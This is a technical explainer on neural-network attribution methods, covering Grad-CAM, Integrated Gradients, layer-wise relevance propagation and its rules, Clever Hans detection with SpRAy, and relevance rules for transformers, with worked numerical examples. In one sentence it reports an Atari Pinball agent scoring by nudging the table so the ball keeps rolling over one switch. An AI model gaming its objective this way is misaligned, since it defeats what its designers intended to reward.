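### Grad-CAM: moving up to the last convolutional layer

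Selvaraju and colleagues wanted maps that differ between classes, so they stopped the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. Its channels respond to things like parts of objects, and they still form a grid that roughly corresponds to positions in the image. For class c, each channel k gets a weight, the average slope of the class score y^c over the Z positions of the channel:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij

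The map is the weighted sum of the channels' activations, with negative values set to 0:

L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

Suppose channel A has activations 4 and 0 at two positions, channel B has 1 and 3, and their weights for "cat" are 0.5 and −0.5. The weighted sums at the two positions are 1.5 and −1.5. The final ReLU sets the negative sum to zero, so only the first position appears on the map. Without the ReLU, the maps sometimes highlighted other classes too.

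In a localization test with the VGG-16 classifier, the box around the top prediction was wrong for 56.5% of images with Grad-CAM and 61.1% with plain gradients. Grad-CAM's map is coarse, however, with 14 × 14 positions for a whole image. Multiplying it by a guided backpropagation map recovers detail, but that detail has the weaknesses of guided backpropagation. The small network has no grid of positions, so Grad-CAM cannot separate x1 from x2.

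### Saturation, and the axioms of Integrated Gradients

None of these methods deals with saturation. A feature can matter a lot and still have a slope of zero, because the output has already risen as far as it can in response to that feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, and then it stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so gradient times input is also 0.

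Their reply is Integrated Gradients, which averages the slope over the whole way from a baseline to the input. They chose it by stating what an attribution should satisfy, because they doubted that experiments could settle the matter. If removing highlighted pixels has a surprising effect, the cause may be the method, the network or the unnatural image that the removal creates. Write F for the output, x for the input and x′ for the baseline. The axioms are:

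- *Sensitivity*: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score.
- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, however their neurons are arranged.
- *Completeness*: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). This implies sensitivity.
- *Dummy*: a feature on which the function doesn't depend gets a score of 0.
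- *Linearity*: the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their separate scores.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

Guided backpropagation lacks implementation invariance, as a second version of the small network shows. For non-negative inputs, y = 2·ReLU(x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1) computes the same function with different neurons. At (2, 1) its gradient is again (0, 2), but guided backpropagation gives (0, 2) for this version and (1, 1) for the original. Sundararajan and colleagues show that layer-wise relevance propagation also lacks this invariance. This is a defect if the aim is to learn how the output depends on the input, but someone studying how a particular network computes its output may want a result that changes with the neurons.

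### How it works, and why the scores add up

Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The fraction α goes from 0 to 1, and the score of feature i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average slope along the line, and the factor in front is how far the feature moved. In the saturation example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in f.

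The scores add up because of the chain rule. When α increases slightly, every feature moves at its own rate, x_i − x′_i, so the output changes at the rate

dF/dα = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂F/∂x_i

Adding up the left side from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change, F(x) − F(x′), and adding up each term on the right over the same range gives that feature's score.

A program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line. If the scores don't add up to the output difference, as completeness requires, the program needs more points. Completeness also makes the sizes of the scores meaningful. For one molecule in a network that predicts chemical activity, Sundararajan and colleagues could attribute 46% of the prediction to pairs of bonded atoms and −3% to all other pairs. In another chemistry network, atoms with different neighbours received identical scores, which seemed wrong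 and led them to a flaw in the network's design.

More than one method satisfies the axioms. Any path from baseline to input along which no feature reverses direction gives a method with implementation invariance, completeness, dummy and linearity. The straight line is the only single path that also gives symmetry, but averages over several paths can have it too. The Shapley–Shubik method from economics is one such average. It switches features from baseline to input one at a time and averages the results over every order. In the small network with baseline (0, 0), switching x1 first gives (0, 2) and switching x2 first gives (1, 1), so Shapley–Shubik gives (0.5, 1.5), while Integrated Gradients gives (0, 2). Sundararajan and colleagues find that the two methods also disagree on the minimum of two inputs, and call the preference between them "somewhat subjective".

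### What the baseline changes

From the baseline (0, 0), the line to (2, 1) passes through the points (2α, α), where x1 is always larger than x2, so the gradient is (0, 2) all the way. The scores are 2 · 0 = 0 for x1 and 1 · 2 = 2 for x2.

If the line starts at (0, 1) instead, it passes through (2α, 1). The gradient is (1, 1) while α is below ½, because x1 is smaller than x2, and (0, 2) after that. The average slope for x1 is therefore ½, and x1 increases by 2, so its score is ½ × 2 = 1. x2 doesn't change, so its score is 0 even though its slope is always at least 1.

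| Baseline | y at the baseline | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

All four rows are correct for the same network and input. The first explains why y is 2 instead of 0 when both inputs start at 0. In the second, x2 is 1 in both the baseline and the input, so only x1 can explain why y is 2 instead of 1. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the choice of baseline as the answer to the question "Compared to what?"

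The first row also shows that Integrated Gradients does not fully solve saturation. Removing x1 halves the output, yet x1 gets no credit, because all along the line from (0, 0) it is already high enough relative to x2 that increasing it further does not change the output. The sensitivity axiom allows this, since it applies only when the input and the baseline differ in a single feature. Ancona and colleagues describe a method that sets each input to zero separately. Here its scores are the losses of 1 and 2 from the first section, which add up to more than y. No set of scores for this network can both match each separate removal and add up to y.

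For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no signal in it, such as a black image. The baseline must have no signal because a slightly altered photograph of a microscope can also score zero for "elephant", and the attribution would then contain traces of the microscope. With a black baseline, however, black pixels have the same value in the baseline and the image, so they get zero attribution and the black ball is again missing from the map.

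Researchers can also average over many baselines. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the scores then add up to the output minus the average baseline output. For example, averaging the rows for (0, 0) and (0, 1) gives scores of (0.5, 1), which add up to 1.5, the output of 2 minus the average baseline output of 0.5. Averaging makes the result less dependent on one arbitrary image, but researchers still have to choose which baselines to include. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that researchers should report the baseline along with the map.

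### Gradients that change while the predictions stay the same

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, attack the claim that the gradient reveals how a classifier decides. Most saliency maps use the gradient of a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit doesn't change the probabilities for any input, because it multiplies each exponential in the softmax by exp(g(x)), which cancels. But it adds the gradient of g to the gradient of every logit, and g can be any differentiable function.

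Suppose y is the small network's logit for class A, and the logit for class B is always 0. At (2, 1), the probability of A is about 0.88, and the gradient of its logit is (0, 2). If we add 5·x1 to both logits, the probability stays the same, but the gradient becomes (5, 2), so x1 goes from irrelevant to most important. Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) changes from (0, 2) to (10, 2). Implementation invariance doesn't prevent this, because A's original and modified logits are different functions, even though the softmax gives the same probabilities in both cases.

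*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows the same thing in VGG19, a real image classifier. After the alteration, heatmaps based on logits tended to highlight the upper left corner regardless of the class, while heatmaps based on probabilities did not change.

Explaining the probability, or the difference between two logits, avoids this exact problem because g cancels in both. In the example, the gradient of the probability is (0, 0.21) before and after the change. But a probability can rise just because another class became less likely, as in feature visualization. Also, the gradient of the log-probability is close to zero for confident predictions, so small accidents of training can dominate it. Srinivas and Fleuret add that a tiny, rapid ripple in the log-probability would barely affect predictions but could greatly change its gradient.

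Another reply is that nobody adds such a function to an ordinary network. Srinivas and Fleuret accept that ordinary gradients are informative and ask why. They suggest that a logit also acts as a rough measure of how typical an image is of its class, so its gradient partly describes what such images look like. To test this, they trained versions of an image classifier whose logits matched the images better or worse. When the match was better, the gradients were better at finding pixels that could be replaced without hurting accuracy. These gradients were even better at finding such pixels for the original network than its own gradients were.

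That result poses a problem for the view that a good map must reveal how one particular network decides. But it is limited to small networks and small images, and it doesn't show how much of an ordinary gradient comes from the part that the softmax cancels. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients at all. It seems safer to conclude only that a map of a logit explains the logit, and that anyone who wants to explain the choice between classes should use a quantity that depends only on that choice.

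### Text, and present use

In a language model, the gradient gives one slope for each number in a token's vector. Multiplying each number by its slope and adding the products gives one score per token. If a token's vector consisted of x1 and x2, the token's score would be 0 + 2 = 2.

Integrated Gradients needs a baseline here too, and Sundararajan and colleagues use vectors of zeros. No token has that vector, so the model never receives such an input in practice. They justify the choice by saying that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. In a model that predicts what kind of answer a question needs, the scores identified "how many" as a sign of a numeric answer and showed that the model used the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

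These methods remain in use. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library for explaining language models, with ten attribution methods. Six use gradients, including the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. The library multiplies gradients by inputs unless the user turns this off, and combines word-fragment scores into whole-word scores. By default it explains logits, because the softmax makes each class's probability depend on the other classes' logits. Srinivas and Fleuret's objection therefore applies to the default setting. When a model generates text, each output token is a separate prediction with its own scores, and the user selects which one to explain. An explanation usually takes seconds. Poché and colleagues report that Mussot and others used the library in an industrial setting in 2026.

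The same library can train sparse autoencoders. It can estimate how much a learned dictionary feature matters for a prediction by multiplying the feature's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. This is gradient times input, applied to dictionary features instead of the model's inputs.

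## Layer-wise relevance propagation: distributing the output backward

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with a network's output and divides it among the neurons in the layer below. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons that feed into it, and continues until every input has a share. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method. The same group, based mainly in Berlin, developed much of the theory that followed.

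### The case for explaining the whole output

Bach and colleagues object to saliency maps because a function's slope at a point has no direct relation to its value there, for example when the function saturates. Someone who asks why the network labelled an image "cat" wants to compare it with an image on the boundary between "cat" and "not cat", where the score is 0, but the gradient does not necessarily point toward such an image. Bach and colleagues therefore want scores that add up to the output, a property called conservation. Positive scores should mark evidence for the class and negative scores evidence against it.

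A linear model meets these demands easily because each weight times its input is a contribution, as in the earlier example of the two investments. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Samek, Arras and colleagues, 2022) argues that a slope does not explain even a linear model, since it stays the same when the input is absent. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* (Horst, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019) presents LRP as a way to extend the linear model's weight-times-input scores to deep networks.

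Gradient times input gives the same scores as LRP for a linear model, so the case for LRP depends on how the two methods behave in deep networks. Samek and colleagues argue that the gradient of a deep network changes so erratically from one input to the next that any method built on it gives noisy maps. They also doubt that a single linear approximation can capture a prediction that combines fine detail with the overall layout of an image. LRP handles one pair of neighbouring layers at a time, and the relation between them is much simpler. At the top, it only has to determine which high-level neurons account for "cat". By the time it reaches the pixels, the relevance is already concentrated on neurons that respond to the part of the image containing the cat.

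LRP also takes about as long as one backward pass, and a fast implementation can produce hundreds of maps per second. It doesn't need a gradient, so it works on classifiers with discontinuous outputs. Bach and colleagues applied it to one they had trained to tell polygons from circles. Pixels near polygons got positive scores, pixels near circles got negative ones, and empty areas got scores close to zero.

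### The basic rule

Let a_j be the activation of neuron j and w_jk the weight from j to neuron k in the next layer. Neuron j then contributes z_jk = a_j · w_jk to the sum that k computes. The basic rule, LRP-0, divides k's relevance R_k in proportion to these contributions:

R_j = Σ_k (z_jk / Σ_i z_ik) · R_k

The fraction is j's share of k's total input, and the outer sum adds up the relevance j receives from all the neurons it feeds. The relevance of the output neuron is the output itself, usually a logit.

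In the small network at (2, 1), where h1 = 3, h2 = 1 and y = 2, the steps are:

1. The output receives 3 from h1 and −1 from h2, for a total of 2. Of its relevance of 2, h1 gets 3/2 · 2 = 3 and h2 gets −1/2 · 2 = −1.
2. h1 receives 2 from x1 and 1 from x2, so it passes 2 of its relevance to x1 and 1 to x2.
3. h2 receives 2 from x1 and −1 from x2, for a total of 1. Its relevance is −1, so x1 gets 2 · (−1) = −2 and x2 gets −1 · (−1) = 1.
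4. The totals are 2 − 2 = 0 for x1 and 1 + 1 = 2 for x2.

The relevance that x2 gets through h2 is positive because x2 holds down a neuron that lowers the output.

Neurons in real networks usually add a constant, the bias, to their weighted sum. If the inputs contribute 3 and the bias 1, a neuron with relevance 4 passes only 3 down to its inputs, and the bias absorbs the rest. Relevance is then only approximately conserved, unless the method spreads the bias's share over the inputs.

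Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints, including conservation, that many rules can satisfy. They warn that satisfying these constraints does not guarantee a meaningful result. For example, a rule could divide the output of 2 in proportion to the absolute sizes of the contributions, 3 and 1. Then h1 would get 1.5 and h2 would get 0.5. These add up to 2, but h2 would get credit for raising the output even though it lowers it.

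### Why the basic rule equals gradient times input

The scores (0, 2) are the same as those from gradient times input, and this holds for every ReLU network without biases. To see why, suppose that every neuron k in some layer has relevance R_k = a_k · g_k, where g_k is the slope of the output with respect to a_k. This is true at the top, where the relevance is y and the slope of y with respect to itself is 1. For an active neuron without a bias, the sum Σ_i z_ik is just its activation a_k. The basic rule therefore gives

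R_j = Σ_k (a_j · w_jk / a_k) · a_k · g_k = a_j · Σ_k w_jk · g_k

where the sum covers the active neurons, since inactive ones have no relevance to pass on. By the chain rule, Σ_k w_jk · g_k is the slope of the output with respect to a_j. The relation thus holds in the next layer down too, and eventually at the inputs, where R_i = x_i · ∂y/∂x_i.

The argument against gradients therefore also applies to the basic rule. Samek and colleagues accept that this rule follows the gradient closely and becomes noisy in deep networks, and they recommend it only for simple functions such as the very top layers. In practice, LRP's other rules distinguish it from gradient methods.

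### Rules for different layers

In the table below, z_j is the contribution of input j to a neuron. The superscripts ⁺ and ⁻ keep only the positive or negative part of a number, and each denominator sums the numerator over all the neuron's inputs.

| Rule | Share of the neuron's relevance that goes to input j | Usual place |
|---|---|---|
| Basic (LRP-0) | z_j / Σz | Very top layers |
| Epsilon | z_j / (Σz ± ε) | Fully connected layers near the top |
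| Gamma | a_j(w_j + γw_j⁺) / Σa(w + γw⁺) | Convolutional layers |
| Alpha-beta, with α − β = 1 | α · z_j⁺/Σz⁺ − β · z_j⁻/Σz⁻ | Convolutional layers |
| z^B | (x_j·w_j − l·w_j⁺ − h·w_j⁻) / Σ(x·w − l·w⁺ − h·w⁻) | First layer, for pixels between l and h |
| w² | w_j² / Σw² | First layer, for inputs of any size |
| Flat | 1 / number of inputs | Lower layers, for a coarser map |

The epsilon rule deals with contributions that nearly cancel. If a neuron receives 3 and −2.9, their sum is 0.1, and the basic rule turns a relevance of 1 into shares of 30 and −29. The epsilon rule adds a constant ε of the same sign to the sum. With ε = 1, the shares are about 2.7 and −2.6. They add up to only 0.09, because the constant absorbs the rest. The rule therefore loses some relevance, but it keeps neurons whose inputs nearly cancel from dominating the map.

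The gamma and alpha-beta rules treat positive and negative contributions differently. Samek and colleagues argue for favouring positive contributions and spreading relevance across neighbouring pixels, because in a stack of convolutional layers it is often hard to establish whether a single pixel helped or hurt. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Montavon, Binder and colleagues, 2019) introduced the gamma rule, in which a larger γ gives positive weights more influence. As γ grows, the rule approaches the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0, which ignores negative contributions. This positive-only rule has no parameters to tune, and Samek and colleagues suggest it as a default for the hidden layers of an unfamiliar ReLU network. However, they find its maps too unselective for typical image classifiers, and later tests raise doubts about how much those maps depend on the network's upper layers.

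The first layer needs its own rules because pixel values, unlike ReLU activations, can be negative, and because a black pixel coded as 0 contributes nothing to any sum. The z^B rule measures each pixel relative to the permitted value that would activate the neuron least, which is the lowest value, l, if the weight is positive and the highest, h, if it is negative. A black pixel can then get relevance from a neuron that responds to darkness, which helps with the black ball that gradient times input could never highlight. The w² rule uses only the weights, not the pixel values.

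The rule for max pooling layers is simpler. These layers pass only the largest of several activations upward, so the neuron with that activation receives all the relevance. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies a typical combination of rules to microscope images of tissue, using the epsilon rule (ε = 1) for the fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule for the convolutional layers.

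### The rule decides which input ranks first

The positive-only rule gives the small network's inputs different relevances from (0, 2). Only h1 contributes positively to the output, so it gets all the relevance, 2, and h2 gets none. Inputs x1 and x2 contributed 2 and 1 to h1, so x1 gets 2/3 · 2 = 1.33 and x2 gets 1/3 · 2 = 0.67.

| Rule | h1 | h2 | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
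| Gamma, γ = 0.5 | 2.57 | −0.57 | 0.86 | 1.14 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 2.40 | −0.40 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Positive-only | 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Basic for the output, positive-only below | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Every rule in the table conserves the output, so conservation cannot be used to choose between them, but they rank the inputs differently. The basic rule ranks x2 first, the positive-only rule ranks x1 first, and the gamma rule's ranking changes somewhere between γ = 0.5 and γ = 1. The mixed version in the last row, which resembles what researchers use on image classifiers, gives a tie.

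Removing inputs only partly helps in choosing between the rules. The losses in the first section were 1 for x1 and 2 for x2, so only the basic rule ranks the inputs correctly, but its score of 0 for x1 is too low. The positive-only rule makes x1 look important because it leaves out h2, the neuron that cancels the effect of raising x1.

The positive-only rule's result also depends on which neurons compute the function. The other version of this network, y = 2·ReLU(x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1), computes the same function for non-negative inputs. At (2, 1), its second neuron is inactive and its first depends only on x2, so the positive-only rule gives (0, 2). The basic rule gives (0, 2) for both versions because it is equivalent here to gradient times input, which depends only on the function.

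Samek and colleagues see the many rules as an advantage, since a researcher with an objective measure of explanation quality can try different combinations and keep the best. But the choice then depends on the measure, and a combination chosen for its score on one test may be no better by any other standard.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

The rules began as heuristics. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, looked for a mathematical reason to prefer some of them. They started with a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by a straight-line formula around a reference point x̃:

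f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σ_i (x_i − x̃_i) · ∂f/∂x_i(x̃)

If f(x̃) = 0, x̃ is called a root, and the terms of the sum can serve as scores for the inputs. For a "building" detector, a good root would be the same photograph with only the building blurred out. Finding such an image for a whole network is slow and may be impossible. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands each neuron separately, because roots are easy to find for a single neuron.

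The neuron h2 shows how different roots lead to different rules. At (2, 1), its activation is 1 and its slopes are 1 in x1 and −1 in x2. The activation becomes 0 wherever x1 equals x2.

| Root | How to reach it from (2, 1) | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Shrink every input to zero | 2 | −1 | Basic |
| (1, 1) | Lower only the inputs with positive weights | 1 | 0 | Positive-only |
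| (1.5, 1.5) | Take the shortest way, with no limits on the inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 | w² |

A root plays the same role as the baseline in Integrated Gradients, except that every neuron has its own. The theory also gives a reason to avoid the basic rule in deep networks. The basic rule's root is at the origin, far from the actual data, so the scores include factors that have little to do with the particular input. The roots for the epsilon and gamma rules are closer to the data. The only alpha-beta rule that fits the framework is the one that uses just the positive contributions.

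Montavon and colleagues prove that the positive-only, w² and z^B rules, each applied to the kind of input it was designed for, give scores that conserve the output and are never negative. But the proof only covers networks with one layer of ReLU neurons whose activations are added together, with no positive biases. It doesn't cover even the small network, because y subtracts h2. Requiring scores that are never negative also assumes that nothing in the image counts against the class. The two properties don't rule out absurd maps either, since, as Montavon and colleagues point out, giving all the relevance to the first pixel would satisfy both.

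Deeper networks require a further assumption. Expanding a neuron's relevance requires knowing how that relevance depends on the layer below, which is also affected by everything above the neuron. The usual solution treats the relevance as the neuron's activation times a constant, R_k = a_k · c_k. In the small network under the positive-only rule, h1 has activation 3 and relevance 2, so c is 2/3. If x2 rises from 1 to 2, both h1 and y become 4, and c rises to 1 because h2 falls to 0, a change that the expansion of h1 ignores. Samek and colleagues argue that in large networks c depends on sums over many neurons, so a change in any one activation has little effect on it. That is plausible for wide layers, but it does not show how large the error is.

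Montavon and colleagues tested the rules on a network that detects a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. The deep Taylor maps conserved the output and put most of the relevance on the target digit, which the z^B rule covered more completely than the other rules did. Squared gradients also gave the target digit more weight than the distractor, but they put considerable weight on the empty border of the image. The network had the one-layer structure and restricted biases that the proof requires, so the result confirms the theory in the case the proof covers.

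### The horse classifier and the source tag

The best-known use of LRP is in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), where Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues looked for image classifiers that succeed in a similar way to the horse Clever Hans. Hans seemed to have learned to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he relied on the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer without seeing the questioner's face.

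One study used LRP to compare two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs. The first was a neural network, and the second was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarizes statistics of small image patches. Both were very accurate at recognizing horses. On a photograph of a horse and rider, the neural network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's relevance lay mostly on a small copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which named the source of the photograph, and researchers had used the collection for years without noticing the tags.

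Lapuschkin and colleagues changed the images to test whether the classifier relied on the tag, since a heatmap alone could only suggest that it did. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly lowered the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score but barely changed the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its label from "car" to "horse". These interventions, which don't depend on LRP's rules, make the finding convincing.

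Inspecting thousands of heatmaps one by one would take far too long. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore automated part of the search with spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy:

1. Compute a relevance map for every image of interest.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Group similar maps with spectral clustering, which also produces a list of numbers called eigenvalues.
4. Look for large gaps between successive eigenvalues, which indicate well-separated groups, and show those groups to a person.

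SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. The relevance was on a horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other surroundings of the sport in another, and on the tag in the remaining two, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones. Because SpRAy clusters the relevance maps instead of the labels or the images, it can separate pictures that receive the same label for different reasons.

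SpRAy also exposed a flaw in the neural network. The network accepted only square images, so a program had padded the borders of the others. Aeroplane pictures mostly have plain blue sky at the edges, and padding them produced a recognizable pattern that the network had learned to use to identify aeroplanes. People had already examined heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, so a separate test again confirmed the finding.

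The same study applied LRP to a network that plays Atari video games. In Pinball, the relevance maps did not highlight the flippers. Recorded games showed that this was because the network scored by nudging the table so that the ball kept rolling over the same switch.

The tag, the padding and the flippers each occupy a specific part of the image, so a heatmap can readily show that a model relies on them. A classifier's reliance on texture or colour would be harder to detect, because the heatmap might cover the horse and look reasonable.

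### Concept relevance propagation

A heatmap shows where the relevant pixels are but not what the network detected there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* addresses this with concept relevance propagation, which follows the relevance through one chosen hidden unit. The method keeps that unit's relevance, sets the relevance of the other units in the layer to zero, and continues the backward pass. This produces a separate heatmap of that unit's part in the decision. The method pairs the heatmap with example images that show what the unit responds to in general, so it combines the two kinds of explanation that feature visualization and saliency maps give separately.

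In the small network under the basic rule, the map through h1 alone is (2, 1) and the map through h2 alone is (−2, 1). They add up to (0, 2), the ordinary LRP scores. The separate maps show that x1 scores 0 because two effects cancel, not because the network ignores it. Someone who saw only the total could not tell which was true.

The paper's example from a real network is a filter in a late convolutional layer of VGG-16 that responds to animals on branches. For a photograph of a bee-eater, a kind of bird, the method attributed the filter's activation to lower-layer channels for feathers, threads or fur and channels for horizontal structures. This suggests that the filter responded to both the animal and the branch in this photograph. But the paper notes that different paths through the network can activate the filter, so the explanation might differ for another photograph. People also named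 the concepts by looking at example images, and the relevance scores do not test whether those names are accurate.

### Text and recurrent networks

For text, LRP scores each word by adding up the scores within its vector, as gradient times input does. *What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2017) applied LRP to a convolutional network and to a simpler classifier based on word counts. In both cases, the sign of a word's score shows whether the word counts for or against a topic, and each topic has its own set of scores.

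Recurrent networks read a text one word at a time and carry information forward in an internal memory. The most common type, the LSTM ("long short-term memory"), multiplies signals by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much of a signal passes. The rules for weighted sums don't cover such products. Suppose a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 4, and the product, 2, has relevance 2. Researchers have proposed dividing the relevance equally, dividing it in proportion to the two values (1.78 for the signal and 0.22 for the gate), or giving it all to the signal, which treats the gate as a weight. The last option did clearly better than the others on standard LSTMs in comparisons that Samek and colleagues describe, which used simulated and real language data. Deep Taylor decomposition also supports this option, with a root at which the signal is zero and the gate is unchanged.

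Samek and colleagues used this rule on a model that answers questions about pictures of simple geometric objects, and counted how often each word was among the three most relevant in its question. For questions about whether two objects have the same shape, "shape" was the most frequent word under LRP (5,534 times) and also when words were removed one at a time (3,001 times). Gradient times input favoured "object", "the" and "thing". For questions about colour, all three methods put "color" first. These results match what a person would expect the model to need, but they are weaker evidence than the tests on the horse classifier, because a model can answer correctly by using words that a person would not. Transformers also multiply activations in their attention layers, and those products need their own rules.

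## Relevance propagation in transformers

The LRP rules described so far divide relevance among the terms of a weighted sum. Transformers compute many weighted sums, but their attention, normalization and gating steps multiply or divide quantities that all depend on the input. In an early application to transformers, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to score attention heads, stopping the backward pass before it reached the inputs. Later work propagated relevance back to the input tokens, but researchers still disagree about which rule to use for attention.

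### Why the older rules fail

In an attention head, each token has a query, a key and a value, which are all weighted combinations of the numbers in its vector. Multiplying one token's query by another's key gives an attention score. The softmax turns these scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. Both multiplications, queries by keys and weights by values, therefore involve two factors that depend on the input.

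Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, show the effect with single numbers. Suppose the input is 3, the query is 4 times the input and the key is 5 times the input. The query is then 12, the key is 15 and their product is 180, so setting the input to 0 lowers the product by 180. The gradient of the product with respect to the input is 4 · 15 + 12 · 5 = 120, so gradient times input gives 3 · 120 = 360. This is twice the true change because it counts the input once through the query and again through the key.

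Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, analyse the step where an attention head multiplies weights by values. They prove that gradient times input generally fails to conserve relevance at this step if the attention scores vary together with the contents of the token vectors. The scores are likely to vary this way because the head computes them from those vectors.

Normalization causes a worse failure. Suppose the small network first divided both inputs by their root mean square, which is 1.58 at (2, 1). Its output would be 2/1.58 = 1.26. Scaling both inputs by the same positive factor would no longer change the output, so the slope in that direction would be zero, and the gradient-times-input scores would sum to zero rather than 1.26. They would be −1.01 for x1 and 1.01 for x2.

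LayerNorm, a common form of normalization, also subtracts the average. Ali and colleagues show that the fraction of relevance passing through it is ε/(ε + Var), where Var is the variance of the numbers and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the variance is 1 and ε is 10⁻⁶, about a millionth of the relevance remains. In a transformer trained on handwritten digits, they found that the summed gradient-times-input scores were almost anticorrelated with the outputs they should have equaled.

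### Holding terms constant

To remedy this, Ali and colleagues treat some quantities as constants while computing the explanation. If the divisor in the normalized small network stays at 1.58, the scores become 0 and 1.26, which add up to the output.

Freezing the attention weights turns the head into an ordinary weighted sum of values, so the basic rule applies. The queries and keys get no relevance, so the scores show which tokens supplied the information the head passed on, but not why the head gave them so much weight.

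Activation functions need a rule because many transformers use smooth curves instead of ReLU. GELU, a common one, multiplies its input z by a factor Φ(z) between 0 and 1. At z = −1, the activation is −0.16 and the slope is −0.08, so gradient times input gives 0.08, which is opposite in sign to the activation. The identity rule passes all of a neuron's relevance to its single input, and holding Φ(z) constant achieves this. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations of LRP for transformers left this step out of the MLP layers.

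Some language models also have gates in their MLP layers, which multiply two signals. The half rule gives each signal half the relevance, although in LSTMs, giving all the relevance to the signal that the gate controls had worked better.

The table follows a summary by Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) in *RelP*.

| Operation | Rule | What stays constant on the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
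| Normalization | LN-rule | The divisor |
| Attention head | AH-rule | The attention weights |
| GELU and similar functions | Identity rule | The factor Φ(z) |
| Gate | Half rule | Half of the product |
| Weighted sum | Basic rule | Nothing |

These rules don't need to be programmed separately, because software for training networks has a "detach" command that makes the backward pass treat a quantity as a constant. Ali and colleagues apply this command to the quantities that the rules hold constant, then compute gradient times input as usual. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) also multiplies the input by a modified gradient to explain forecasts. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches LRP rules to the individual operations that the software records, so the rules don't depend on the architecture. Attribution graphs, a later method based on dictionary features, also treat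 the attention weights and normalization divisors as constants.

To test their rules, Ali and colleagues replaced every word of a text with a placeholder, then restored the words in order of relevance, starting with the most relevant. If the relevance scores are good, the probability of the correct class should rise quickly. On movie-review sentences, the area under this probability curve was 0.847 for gradient times input, 0.855 with frozen attention weights, 0.907 with frozen normalization and 0.908 with both. Freezing normalization also accounted for most of the gain on the other datasets. On longer reviews, freezing only the attention weights lowered the area slightly, from 0.920 to 0.911.

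### AttnLRP: propagating through the softmax

A word can matter because it directs attention to another word. Frozen attention weights give it no credit for that. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, therefore continue the backward pass through the attention weights:

1. Half of the head's relevance goes to the values and half to the attention weights.
2. The relevance of the weights passes through the softmax to the attention scores.
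3. Half of each score's relevance goes to the query and half to the key.

For the second step, let a_i be a score, s_i the resulting weight and R(s_i) the weight's relevance. A first-order Taylor expansion at the actual scores gives

R(a_i) = a_i · (R(s_i) − s_i · Σ_j R(s_j))

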